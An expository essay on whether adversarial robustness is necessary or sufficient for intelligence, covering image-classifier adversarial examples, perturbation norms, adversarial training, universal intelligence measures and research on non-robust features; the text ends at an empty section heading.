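# Is adversarial robustness necessary or sufficient for intelligence?

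## What the question asks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning system gets it wrong. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a photograph of a giant panda to GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, which labelled it "panda". They then raised or lowered every value in the image by the same tiny amount, using the network's internals to choose the direction for each one. The new picture looks the same to a human, but GoogLeNet labelled it "gibbon". Its confidence rose from 57.7% for the panda to 99.3% for the gibbon, according to Zhang and Li (2018) in *Adversarial Examples*, a review of the field.

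Such cases are easy to produce. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) describes another, in which a network correctly recognised a golden retriever, then labelled it a cabbage butterfly. The attack came from a demonstration script for a commercial mathematics package, with only one significant edit reported, a change to the name of the target.

Changes this small don't make people mistake a panda for a gibbon, and other animals seem similarly unaffected. Some infer that an intelligent agent must be robust to such changes, so a system fooled by them is not intelligent, whatever else it can do. Others hold that this robustness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intelligence.

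The panda is a poor example of the contrast with people, though. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change to the image is smaller than 1/255 of the range from black to white, the smallest step in a standard image file, so saving the picture would erase the change. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) notes that many changes of this kind are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. If a viewer gives the same answer to two identical pictures, that shows nothing about how human vision copes with an attack.

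### Attacks, budgets and robust accuracy

A network receives an image as a list of numbers. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values for each pixel (red, green and blue), or 150,528 in all, and each can be scaled to run from 0 to 1. An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to such a list, found by searching for the change that most alters the network's response.

"Small" needs a measure, and a rule for measuring the size of a change is a *norm*. The ℓ∞ norm takes the largest change to any one value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The *perturbation budget*, written ε, is the largest size that the attacker may use. Write x for the input, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation and p(c | x + δ) for the probability that the network assigns to class c after the change. An attack succeeds when two conditions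 hold together:

the class c with the largest p(c | x + δ) is not y, and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

*Adversarial robustness* is the ability to keep the correct response under every change within the budget. Nobody can check every change, since even a tiny budget allows more images than any computer could try. Researchers therefore report *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a system still answers correctly under the strongest attacks tried. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this figure is an upper bound, because an undiscovered attack may be stronger. They give a typical example from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. A standard network classifies 94.78% of the clean test images correctly, but its robust accuracy is 0% under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

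The searches behind such figures are usually *white-box attacks*, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The US standards agency NIST (2025) explains that this strong assumption is made to test a system against the worst case. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. These attacks use the same method to adjust the input instead, increasing the loss while the parameters stay fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues did this in a single step, computing which direction of change in each input value would increase the loss and moving the value by ε in that direction. Later attacks take many smaller steps and bring the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) strongly advise against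 relying on the single-step version, which is often too weak to find the worst change.

*Adversarial training* puts the attack inside the training loop. The network's parameters θ now have to solve

minimise over θ the average, over the training data, of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ).

In practice, the computer takes a batch of images, searches for the worst perturbation of each, updates the parameters on the perturbed images with their correct labels, and repeats. Standard training skips this search and only minimizes average loss on ordinary data. Mądry and colleagues conclude that it is unsurprising when a network trained this way fails against an adversary.

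### Why chosen changes succeed where noise fails

Zhang and Li illustrate the mechanism with an input of ten numbers (2, −1, 3, −2, 2, 2, 1, −4, 5, 1) and a model that multiplies each number by a weight of +1 or −1 and adds the results. The score is −3, which the usual conversion turns into a 5% probability of "class 1". Raising every number with a positive weight by 0.5 and lowering every number with a negative weight by 0.5 adds half a point to the score for each number. The score rises to 2, and the probability of class 1 rises to 88%.

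If a coin toss had decided the direction of each of the ten changes instead, only 11 of the 1,024 possible outcomes would have raised the score above zero. In most of the others, the changes would have largely cancelled out.

The general case needs little more. Let the score be w·x, the sum of d input values each multiplied by its weight, and let every weight have size m. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget ε moves each value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. Each move contributes εm, and the d contributions add up to

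worst change = εmd.

With random signs each contribution is +εm or −εm, with an average of zero and a variance of ε²m². Variances of independent terms add, so the sum has variance dε²m², and its typical size is the square root of that:

random change ≈ εm√d.

The ratio between them is √d, whatever the values of ε and m. For a 224 by 224 colour image, it is √150,528, or about 388. An attacker can shift the score by 5 points, with weights of size 1 as in the small example, by changing each value by only 0.000033, which is less than a hundredth of one step in an ordinary image file. Random changes of that size would typically shift the score by 0.013.

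*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves the √d gap for linear classifiers. Real networks are not linear, but many consist of linear pieces, and Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extend the result to nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary (the surface in input space where the answer switches) is nearly flat close to the input. They also show that an attacker who can search only within a randomly chosen set of k independent directions needs a change about √(d/k) times as long as the best possible one. With a random 1% of the directions, the factor is only 10, so an attack that is mostly random and only slightly optimized can still be small.

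Networks tolerate camera noise because it is unlikely to line up with their weights. Training on noise is therefore poor preparation for an attack. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and attacked it with their single-step method at ε = 0.25. It misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits. A copy trained on digits with random changes of +ε or −ε at every pixel did hardly better, at 86.2%, while adversarial training reduced the error to 17.9%. Stronger attacks would presumably have raised that last figure. So the ability of people and animals to recognise things through static, rain or dim light is no evidence of how they would fare against changes chosen to fool them. The two abilities differ by a factor that grows with the size of the input.

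### How large a small change is

Experiments on machines and on animals use different norms to limit the size of perturbations, so a common scale makes them easier to compare. If a perturbation changes each of d values by at most ε, its ℓ2 length is at most ε√d.

| Change (values scaled from 0 to 1) | ℓ2 length |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 |
| ℓ∞ budget 1/255, 224 by 224 colour image | at most 1.5 |
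| ℓ∞ budget 8/255, 32 by 32 colour image | at most 1.7 |
| ℓ∞ budget 4/255, 224 by 224 colour image | at most 6.1 |
| ℓ∞ budget 32/255, 224 by 224 colour image | at most 48.7 |
| Distance between two 224 by 224 images of pure random noise | about 158 |

Changing every value in a large image by the smallest step its file can store is thus a smaller change in ℓ2 terms than turning one black pixel white. Neither norm measures what a viewer would notice. Borji (2022) points out in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* that a slight rotation, which people barely register, is a large change in either norm, while removing a few important edges can be a small change in the norm and still alter what people see.

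### Keeping the right answer and keeping the same answer

The word "robust" covers two properties that are easy to confuse. A system is *insensitive* to a change if it gives the same answer afterwards. It is robust to the change if its answer afterwards is correct. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three different definitions of a successful attack in the literature. Write h for the system's answer, c for the correct answer, x for the original input and x′ for the altered one. Then the attacker succeeds if

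- h(x′) ≠ h(x): the answer has changed ("prediction change");
- h(x′) ≠ c(x): the answer is wrong for the original input ("corrupted instance");
- h(x′) ≠ c(x′): the answer is wrong for the altered input ("error region").

The definitions agree when the system's original answer is correct and the alteration doesn't change what the correct answer is. Both conditions hold in the panda example, but they can fail in other cases. For example, a program that answers "panda" to every image is perfectly insensitive, but its robust accuracy is 10% on a test with ten equally common classes.

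Or take a scanned price list with a decimal point two pixels wide and two pixels high. Erasing the point is a change of ℓ2 length 3.5, well inside the 6.1 of the table, and it turns 12.50 into 1250. A system that goes on reading 12.50 has been insensitive and is now wrong, a fault that researchers call excessive invariance. (Under an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 the attacker could not do this, because the point would only fade a little.)

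Diochnos and colleagues argue for the error-region definition, the only one of the three that guarantees a real mistake. It is hard to apply because the altered inputs are usually unlabelled, so *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) adopts the corrupted-instance definition instead. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* likewise counts an answer as wrong if it differs from the label that people gave the clean image. Most published robust accuracies use this convention, and they measure robustness only if the perturbation budget is too small to change the correct answer. With a larger budget, the benchmark rewards a system for keeping its original answer even when the correct answer has changed. Arguments about intelligence also confuse robustness with insensitivity. An animal that does not react to a change is insensitive to it,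 but this shows that the animal perceives correctly only if the change did not call for a reaction.

### Two notions of intelligence

In everyday use and in most psychological testing, intelligence means competence across many tasks. Good performance on a varied set of problems is evidence of intelligence, but no single performance is conclusive. This notion is vague about which tasks count and how much, but it is testable, and people apply it to animals and machines without much difficulty.

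Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted something exact enough to cover humans, dogs, flies and computer programs alike. Their informal version is that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." The agent, π, receives observations and rewards from an environment, μ, and responds with actions. Its goal is to collect reward, so that any game, puzzle or problem becomes an environment with suitable rewards. The formal measure is

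Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), with the sum taken over all environments μ that a computer could simulate.

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that plays one game superbly but fails to exploit even trivial regularities anywhere else. Its Υ is therefore very low, below that of a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward.

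Nobody can compute Υ exactly, because K is not computable. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, aimed to turn Υ into a practical test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor to give simple environments more weight.

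How much adversarial robustness matters depends on how environments are weighted. Neither notion of intelligence mentions perturbations, but robustness counts under both to the extent that hostile inputs occur among the tasks. An environment that computes white-box attacks on a particular agent will generally have to contain a description of that agent. If the agent is a large network, the description is long, so the environment has minute weight on Legg and Hutter's measure. Hostile environments that exploit a weakness common to many agents can be simpler and count for more. An agent could therefore be fragile under white-box attack and lose almost nothing on this measure, but score much lower if environments with capable opponents were given more weight.

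### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

The question covers two logically independent claims. The *necessity claim* is that anything intelligent is robust, so one intelligent but fragile agent would refute it. The *sufficiency claim* is that anything robust is intelligent, so one robust but unintelligent system would refute it.

The panda example refutes neither claim. GoogLeNet in 2014 was fragile, but it only sorted pictures into categories, so, like Deep Blue, it was not intelligent on either notion. If robustness is necessary for intelligence, a fragile system should not be intelligent, so GoogLeNet fits the necessity claim. The sufficiency claim is only about robust systems. The same goes for most of the networks in the early literature on adversarial examples. A fragile system counts against necessity only if it is also broadly capable.

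A counterexample to sufficiency is much easier to find, at least if the claim covers every task. Consider a device that reports "day" or "night" from the average brightness of a photograph. If an attacker can change each pixel value by at most ε, the average can shift by at most ε. With ε at 4/255, an attack can change the device's answer only on photographs whose average brightness is already within 4/255 of its threshold. The device is robust on nearly all photographs, but nobody would call it intelligent. The sufficiency claim is therefore plausible only if it means robustness at something difficult, such as recognising objects as reliably as people do. The question is then whether a system could be that robust without being intelligent.

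Each claim also has a conceptual and an empirical reading. On the conceptual reading, robustness is part of what "intelligent" means, and a coherent description of an intelligent but fragile agent is enough to refute necessity, even if no such agent exists. The empirical reading concerns the agents that evolution and engineering actually produce, so the evidence has to come from real animals and machines. Switching between the two readings can make the claim untestable. Someone who presents necessity as a finding about animals, and then denies that any capable but fragile machine is "really" intelligent, has turned the finding into a definition.

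The answer also depends on how much robustness is required. No learner can be robust at every budget, because a large enough change replaces the panda with a photograph of a gibbon, and the right answer changes with it. Even modest budgets can be too much for an imperfect learner. Diochnos and colleagues prove this for problems whose inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits. If an attacker may flip about 1.17√n bits of each input, they can raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. For strings of 10,000 bits, that is about 117 flips. In this setting, a learner can avoid that result only if it starts with a lower error rate or the attacker has a smaller budget, so an all-or-nothing claim that intelligence requires robustness can demand the impossible. The proof does not cover natural images or sounds, so it does not show that animals must be fragile.

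A more defensible claim is that more intelligent agents tend to be more robust. One exception would not refute this tendency. Evidence against it would be a set of systems whose capability rises substantially while their robust accuracy, on the same task and within the same budget, stays flat or falls. The attacks must also be comparable. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound that drops as the search for adversarial examples improves, so results from a full white-box search on a network are not directly comparable with results from showing a person a few altered pictures.

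## The case that an intelligent agent must be robust

### The argument from animals

People who think that intelligence requires robustness often start from animals. A rat or a honeybee has a far smaller brain than a person, yet neither seems to mistake food for a predator because the light reaching its eyes changed by one per cent. In full, the argument goes like this:

1. Animals with simple brains go on recognising what matters to them when their input changes very slightly.
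2. An ability that even simple brains have is not a by-product of high intelligence. It came early, and evolution built the later abilities on top of it.
3. A machine that a tiny change can throw off therefore lacks something that every intelligent creature we know of had from the start, and whatever it achieves, it achieves without the usual foundation.

The second premise has some independent support. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is the observation that tasks people find effortless, such as walking, are hard for machines, while chess is comparatively easy for them. A common explanation is that evolution had hundreds of millions of years to perfect skills like walking. Stable perception could be another such skill, easy to overlook because every animal seems to have it. It is also hard to build into machines. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and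 colleagues, 2024), a plan for making AI safer by studying brains, reports that the most capable robust networks for the CIFAR image collections, whose pictures are only 32 pixels wide, took about as much computation to train as the language model GPT-3.5 and still lagged behind people.

Published versions of the argument are usually broader and give simple brains no special part. Mineault and colleagues contrast brittle AI with the brain, whose sensory systems "are robust". They credit mammals, birds and cephalopods (octopuses and their relatives) with coping flexibly with unfamiliar situations, but where they discuss adversarial examples they propose to study humans and "potentially primates and rodents". Ott (2019), in *Questions to Guide the Future of Artificial Intelligence Research*, likewise says that the brain is not susceptible to adversarial attacks. On this argument, the brain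 shows that robust perception is possible, which is a good reason for engineers to study brains but does not make robustness a condition of intelligence. Ott's views also fit awkwardly with the claim that intelligence requires robustness, since he holds that intelligence doesn't arise from solving perception. He points out that other animals see and hear well without thinking as people do, so he regards better vision systems as somewhat beside the point.

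The most careful statement of the factual premise is the "crocodile conjecture" in Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, which concerns people. Wichmann and Geirhos change each pixel in a photograph of bananas by at most 1% of its range, and ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, then labels it a crocodile. They conjecture that no change of that size would make a person see a crocodile. To refute this, someone would have to take an arbitrary picture, choose the wrong answer in advance, and get human viewers to see it while staying within the 1% limit. Pictures that are merely hard, ambiguous or illusory don't count. Wichmann and Geirhos think it exceedingly unlikely that anyone will succeed, but they grant that strictly speaking the answer is unknown. The conjecture is hard to test because the usual attacks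 need gradients, which give the effect of each small change on the output. Attackers can't get these from a brain, and a person's answers also vary from one trial to the next. A post on the forum LessWrong, *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, goes further and argues that such changes do not exist in general, so that even full access to a person's brain would not help an attacker find them, but nobody can yet run the experiment that would test this belief.

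However, we don't know whether rats and bees are adversarially robust either, because nobody has had the access to a living brain that a white-box attack requires. Everyday observation shows only that animals cope with random changes, and networks mostly do too. Simple animals might look robust partly because their eyes take in so little. A fruit fly's eye samples roughly 700 points at a time, so the √d advantage of chosen changes over random ones, where d is the number of inputs, is only about 27-fold.

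The closest thing to a white-box attack on a fly is an attack on a model of its visual system. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests a network whose connections follow the fly's mapped wiring. The network withstood flicker and noise, but optimised patterns on an approaching object made it miss the collision. A live fly might do better, but after this result it can no longer be presumed that a simple brain's wiring is enough to protect it. Interference can also disrupt other kinds of biological recognition. *Attack and Defense in Cellular Decision-Making* (Rademaker, Bengio and François, 2019) draws a formal analogy between adversarial attacks and antagonists, which are molecules that stop immune cells from signalling correctly.

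Even if every animal were robust, it would not follow that intelligence requires robustness. Nearly all animals with nervous systems seem to sleep, but few people conclude that an intelligent machine would have to sleep. The argument also needs a reason why intelligence would fail without robustness. One candidate is that a fragile system has no real concepts. Another is that it cannot reliably achieve its goals.

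### The argument from understanding

*Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers evolved images by mutation and selection, keeping those that an image-recognition network labelled most confidently. Some of the results looked like television static, and the network labelled such static a lion with near certainty.

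Many people feel that this settles the matter. Someone who has the concept of a lion can recognise typical lions and tell that other things are not lions. A system that confidently applies the word to static has learned some pattern that happens to go with lions in photographs. Planning and explaining require thoughts about lions, which such a pattern does not provide. On this argument, the system lacks the concept, and a system without concepts is not intelligent. Huang (2024), in *Eight challenges in developing theory of intelligence*, lists adversarial robustness among the eight, and under the heading of causal learning says that a deep network learns "not a concept but merely a statistical correlation". He thinks this prevents the network from working out what would have happened if things had been different, an ability he calls a hallmark of intelligence.

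There is evidence that some networks did learn the wrong thing. Wichmann and Geirhos describe tests with pictures that combine the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People almost always answered "cat". Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, went by texture in 57.1% to 82.8% of cases, depending on their design. Another network, which could use only small patches of an image and not overall shape, did about as well on ordinary photographs as several standard networks. Evidently, classifying those photographs did not require a grasp of shape. This evidence is ageing, and the gap between networks and people has narrowed. Later networks rely more on shape, and by 2021 two of the 52 that Geirhos and others tested were better than people, on an overall measure, at recognising distorted or unusual pictures.

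*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) reports that findings like these led researchers to regard the intelligence of networks as, if anything, "alien" and "brittle". A concept is brittle if it fails the system that uses it, but it can be alien just by differing from ours. Labeling static "lion" is clear evidence that a network's concept is alien, but it is evidence of brittleness only if the network had some use for telling static from lions.

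### How much of image space a network labels "cat"

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli turned the complaint about static into something they could measure. For a class such as "cat", Salvatore and colleagues define a network's *perceptual manifold* as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with high confidence:

{ x in [0, 1]^D : p(cat | x) > 0.9 }.

D is the number of values in an image, which is 3,072 for the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. The threshold is strict, since networks trained to be robust typically assign only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they classify correctly.

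Nobody can list the members of this set, so Salvatore and colleagues sample it. They start from a picture of random noise and change its values in the direction that most increases log p(cat | x). Any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1 is set to the nearest limit. They repeat this until the probability passes 0.9, keep the picture, and start again from new noise.

Then they estimate how many dimensions the samples occupy. One measure, the *participation ratio*, uses the variances λ of the samples along a set of uncorrelated directions:

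d = (Σλ)² / Σλ².

With variances of 4, 4 and 0, the ratio is 8²/32 = 2. Raising the third variance to 0.1 increases the ratio only to 2.05, because directions in which the samples barely vary have little effect on it.

The other measure compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In a set of d dimensions, the second distance is more than r times the first with probability r^(−d). For r = 1.1, this is true of about 15% of samples in 20 dimensions and almost none in 500, so d can be estimated from the observed ratios. When d is large, the method needs an enormous number of samples. With fewer, it underestimates d, so Salvatore and colleagues treat their figures for networks as lower bounds.

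| Set of images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | about 10 | 20 to 24 |
| Same class, standard network (of 3,072) | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Same class, most robust networks (of 3,072) | about 250 | at least about 150 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | about 20 | not estimated |
| Same class, standard ResNet-50 (of 150,528) | over 130,000 | not estimated |

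Salvatore and colleagues found the same with CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. Ordinary photographs typically score about 0.3 against a loose description such as "an image of a cat", and white noise scores about 0.25. They required a score of 0.6 and could still reach it from noise almost anywhere, and the resulting images all looked like noise. The sets of these images had a participation ratio above 135,000, both for descriptions like "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

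Why should this make a network fragile? If the "cat" set runs close to every point in image space, it also runs close to every photograph of a dog, and a small change will carry the dog across. Salvatore and colleagues work out a simplified case in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

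(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 comes from the fact that two independent random values between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6. In each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks, nothing can close that gap. In the d directions that it has, it reaches out a distance R towards the image. For a set of 10 dimensions the first term is about 510, while for one of 3,060 it is only 2.

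If R is close to zero, the second term is d/6 and the total is D/6 whatever the set's dimension. A set therefore has to be wide as well as high-dimensional to come near everything. Their simulation used radii between 6 and 30, chosen to give the ellipsoid roughly the estimated volume of a real network's "cat" set. The squared distance fell from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rose. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, which is still about four times what an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows on images of this size. The model gets the trend right but does not by itself explain attacks as small as the real ones.

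The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional sets, and Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust accuracy. The dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, although nobody had trained the networks to reduce it. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from nearly zero to about 600. For a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, a person would recognise samples from a few of the lowest-dimensional classes as a horse, a dog or a deer. For one with 43.21%, every sample still looked like noise, so a network can become considerably more robust before its concepts look at all like ours.

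The correlation is less surprising given that the search starts from random noise, which varies equally in all directions and so has a participation ratio of 3,072. If the noise barely has to change before the network labels it a cat, the samples keep almost all of that ratio. A figure of 3,060 therefore means, in large part, that tiny chosen changes to noise are enough to fool the network. Dimension and fragility are then partly measures of the same thing, although the search starts from noise and the robust accuracies concern photographs. Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search from photographs, and the distances closely tracked those from noise.

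The figure of 10 for humans describes the photographs in a dataset, but people would also accept many other pictures as cats, including drawings and grainy copies. If people are robust, they call every slightly altered version of a cat photograph a cat. Slight alterations can go in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images people call cats must strictly have 3,072 dimensions too. The set can still be very thin in most of them, which would keep its participation ratio low. The important difference between the two sets is therefore their width, which the word "dimension" tends to obscure.

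Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network probably cannot become robust until its concepts match human ones in dimension. This is a condition on robustness, but the argument from understanding needs a condition on intelligence, namely that nothing can be intelligent unless its concepts cover about the same inputs as ours. No measurement on image classifiers could establish that. The study does help the argument by showing that the static labelled "lion" was not a rare case, since almost any picture can be changed slightly so that a standard network confidently labels it "lion".

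One reply is that such errors show what the network's training left out. Training on photographs rewards correct labels for photographs, but it includes no static and so doesn't penalise any label for static. *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)* observes that on this account the network does what its designers built it to do. The LessWrong essay *ironing out the squiggles* describes a similar view, on which the program is fine and the fault lies with people who wrote a test that did not imply the behaviour they wanted. The format explains only part of the problem. A classifier with ten labels cannot answer "none of these", but nothing forces it to be 90% confident, and CLIP can give a picture a low score against every description.

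Even if the recogniser is at fault, the system may still have the concept. People with face blindness cannot tell their friends apart by sight, but they know what a face is. A system with many abilities could likewise be bad at recognising cats and still know a great deal about them. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues more generally that machines may combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people do not. If so, even the most capable systems will sometimes fail at seemingly obvious tasks, and those failures on their own do not show a lack of general intelligence. A defender of the argument can answer that these failures are not occasional, because inputs that cause them lie close to every image. But such inputs can be plentiful and yet almost impossible to hit by chance in a space with so many dimensions, as *solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*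 explains, so they do harm only when something searches for them.

### The argument from agency

The argument from agency is that intelligence includes the ability to achieve goals in many environments, including hostile ones, where a fragile agent fails. An agent acts on what it perceives, so whoever gains from its mistakes has a reason to search for inputs that cause them. Con artists practise on their victims, and harmless insects have evolved to resemble wasps. The argument doesn't depend on evidence about animals or on what a concept is. Piekniewski (2016), in *Adversarial red flag*, gives an everyday version, writing that a fully autonomous car needs to understand its surroundings and "cannot possibly be fooled" into taking dust on the windscreen for an Indian elephant.

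Legg and Hutter's measure Υ, the weighted sum of an agent's expected rewards V, makes it possible to see how much the argument proves. Let H be the set of hostile environments. Compare a robust agent π with a fragile agent π′ that does equally well everywhere outside H. All the other terms cancel, and since V lies between 0 and 1,

Υ(π) − Υ(π′) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · [V(π, μ) − V(π′, μ)] ≤ Σ 2^(−K(μ)), with both sums taken over H.

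Fragility lowers the agent's intelligence score by at most the total weight of the environments that exploit it, and there is no threshold at which the agent stops being intelligent.

Environments that contain a full description of the agent add almost nothing to that weight, but an attacker doesn't need one. Mineault and colleagues describe attacks that repeatedly adjust an input according to the system's answers, without knowing how the system works inside. An environment that tries small changes and keeps those that lower the agent's reward is a short program, so its weight is not negligible, and it works against any agent that has the weakness. This is the best point in the argument's favour, and it means that nobody can dismiss the loss as negligible just because white-box attacks, which rely on knowledge of the agent's internals, are unusual. Trial-and-error attacks do need many tries,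 however, which gives an agent that learns quickly time to notice that something is wrong.

A fragile agent can also make up for its losses in hostile environments by doing better in ordinary ones. Huang notes that adversarial training, still the most effective defence he knows of, somewhat lowers a network's accuracy on ordinary inputs. As an invented example, suppose the environments' weights add up to 1 and a robust agent earns 0.65 in every environment, while a fragile one earns 0.70 in ordinary environments and nothing in hostile ones. If hostile environments have 2% of the weight, the fragile agent scores 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.686 and counts as more intelligent. The robust agent scores higher only when hostile environments have more than about 7% of the weight.

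Scoring each agent on its worst environment instead of its average would make robustness a strict requirement, but the score could not separate intelligent agents from the rest. A single exploitable weakness would be enough to fail an agent, but every deterministic agent that a computer can run would fail anyway. For any such agent, there is an environment that computes the agent's next action and rewards only the alternatives, so the agent earns nothing. A thermostat and the best planner anyone could write would therefore both get a worst-case score of zero.

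An agent's own planning can produce optimised inputs even without an adversary. Many agents generate possible plans and choose the one that a learned model scores highest. If a thousand plans are equally good, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the chosen plan will be overrated by 3.2 points on average. With a million plans, the average is 4.9 points. Using the model's gradients to improve a plan increases the overrating further, for the same reason that white-box attacks do more damage than noise. So the more such an agent searches, the more it needs a scoring model that is robust to that search.

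This version of the argument is stronger in one way, since it applies even where the agent has no adversary. But it requires something other than adversarial robustness as researchers measure it, which concerns small changes to familiar inputs. A search can reach plans unlike anything familiar, and a judge that is perfectly robust to small changes may still be badly wrong about them. An agent can also limit the damage without a better judge. It can consult several judges, stop searching earlier, or try a plan on a small scale first. Piekniewski mentions a similar remedy for the car, which can check its camera against radar and laser sensors, though he doubts that this solves the whole problem.

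If fragility reduces an agent's reward, one would expect capable learners to get rid of it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that AI safety researchers often assumed this. It disputes the assumption by citing game-playing programs that beat the best humans but still fall to adversarial attacks. An agent can also stop losing reward in other ways, such as avoiding the situations where it is exploited, just as a person who is cheated at cards every Friday can stay home instead of learning to follow the dealer's hands.

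## The case that intelligence does not require robustness

A capable learner gets rid of a weakness only if the weakness harms it, and the patterns that make a network fragile may help it label ordinary photographs correctly. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether they do in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). Their result is the main empirical support for the view that a fragile system can be intelligent and may even be using its information well.

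### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they then picked one of the ten classes at random, such as "cat" for a picture of a ship, and searched for a perturbation that made the network give that answer. They limited each perturbation to an ℓ2 length of 0.5, less than a third of the change that turns one black pixel white. They labeled each perturbed photograph with its randomly chosen class, so the ship was labeled "cat". To a person, the labels in the resulting dataset look random.

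A new network trained only on this collection correctly labeled 63.3% of the ordinary photographs it was tested on. Guessing would have scored 10%, and a network trained on the original photographs scored 95.3%.

The second network could learn about cats from perturbed images of ships because only the perturbations were correlated with the labels. A perturbed ship still has its hull, but the new labels were random, so hulls were labeled "cat" no more often than "truck", and the network could learn nothing from them. If the perturbations had been specific to the first network, learning to detect them would not have helped the second network recognize cats in ordinary photographs. Since it did well on ordinary photographs, they must contain the same faint patterns.

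The perturbation might add a faint visible trace, such as the outline of a cat, and a follow-up study found that such traces could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment controls for this. Ilyas and colleagues relabeled every class as the next one on the list, so that all dogs became "frogs". A network that learns from visible shapes in this training set will call dog shapes "frog" and get ordinary dogs wrong. The network trained this way still scored 43.7%.

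On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects, the two versions scored 87.9% and 64.4%. These figures are harder to interpret because 118 of the 203 original categories are dogs. If the test set drew equally on every category, a program that always answered "dog" would score 58%, although nothing in the relabelled collections would teach a network to do that.

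Ilyas and colleagues call the faint patterns *non-robust features*. A feature here is any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

the average of y · f(x) is above zero,

and it is also robust if

the average of ( min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ) is still above zero.

Suppose the first average is 0.3. If an attacker can move f by 0.1, the second average is 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can move f by 1, the second average is −0.7 and the feature indicates the wrong class. Standard training rewards only a high first average. In *Malevolent Machine Learning*, published in Communications of the ACM, Ilyas explains that a floppy ear still indicates a dog after a small change to the pixels, but such a change can hide a fainter pattern that also indicates the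 class.

The result holds beyond everyday photographs. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-label version on five kinds of medical image. The new network reached 59.2% accuracy on tissue samples, against 11% for guessing, and 81.6% on a pneumonia test, against 50% for guessing. The researchers also used adversarial training to discourage a network from relying on fragile patterns. That network reached 76.1% on the tissue samples, against 88.6% for a standard network, so the fragile patterns seem to carry diagnostic information that the robust network could not replace.

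Fragile patterns may also cause some mistakes when nobody is attacking. *Natural Jammers* (2026) looks for such mistakes among unaltered photographs that a standard network gets wrong and a robust one gets right. On balance, the patterns still help with ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 95.3% to 90.8%.

None of this shows that every successful attack uses a predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn anything general. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning flaws specific to one set of weights. A defender of fragile systems can point to information the network gains when an attack uses a predictive pattern, but not when it exploits a bug.

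### Do the fragile patterns mean anything?

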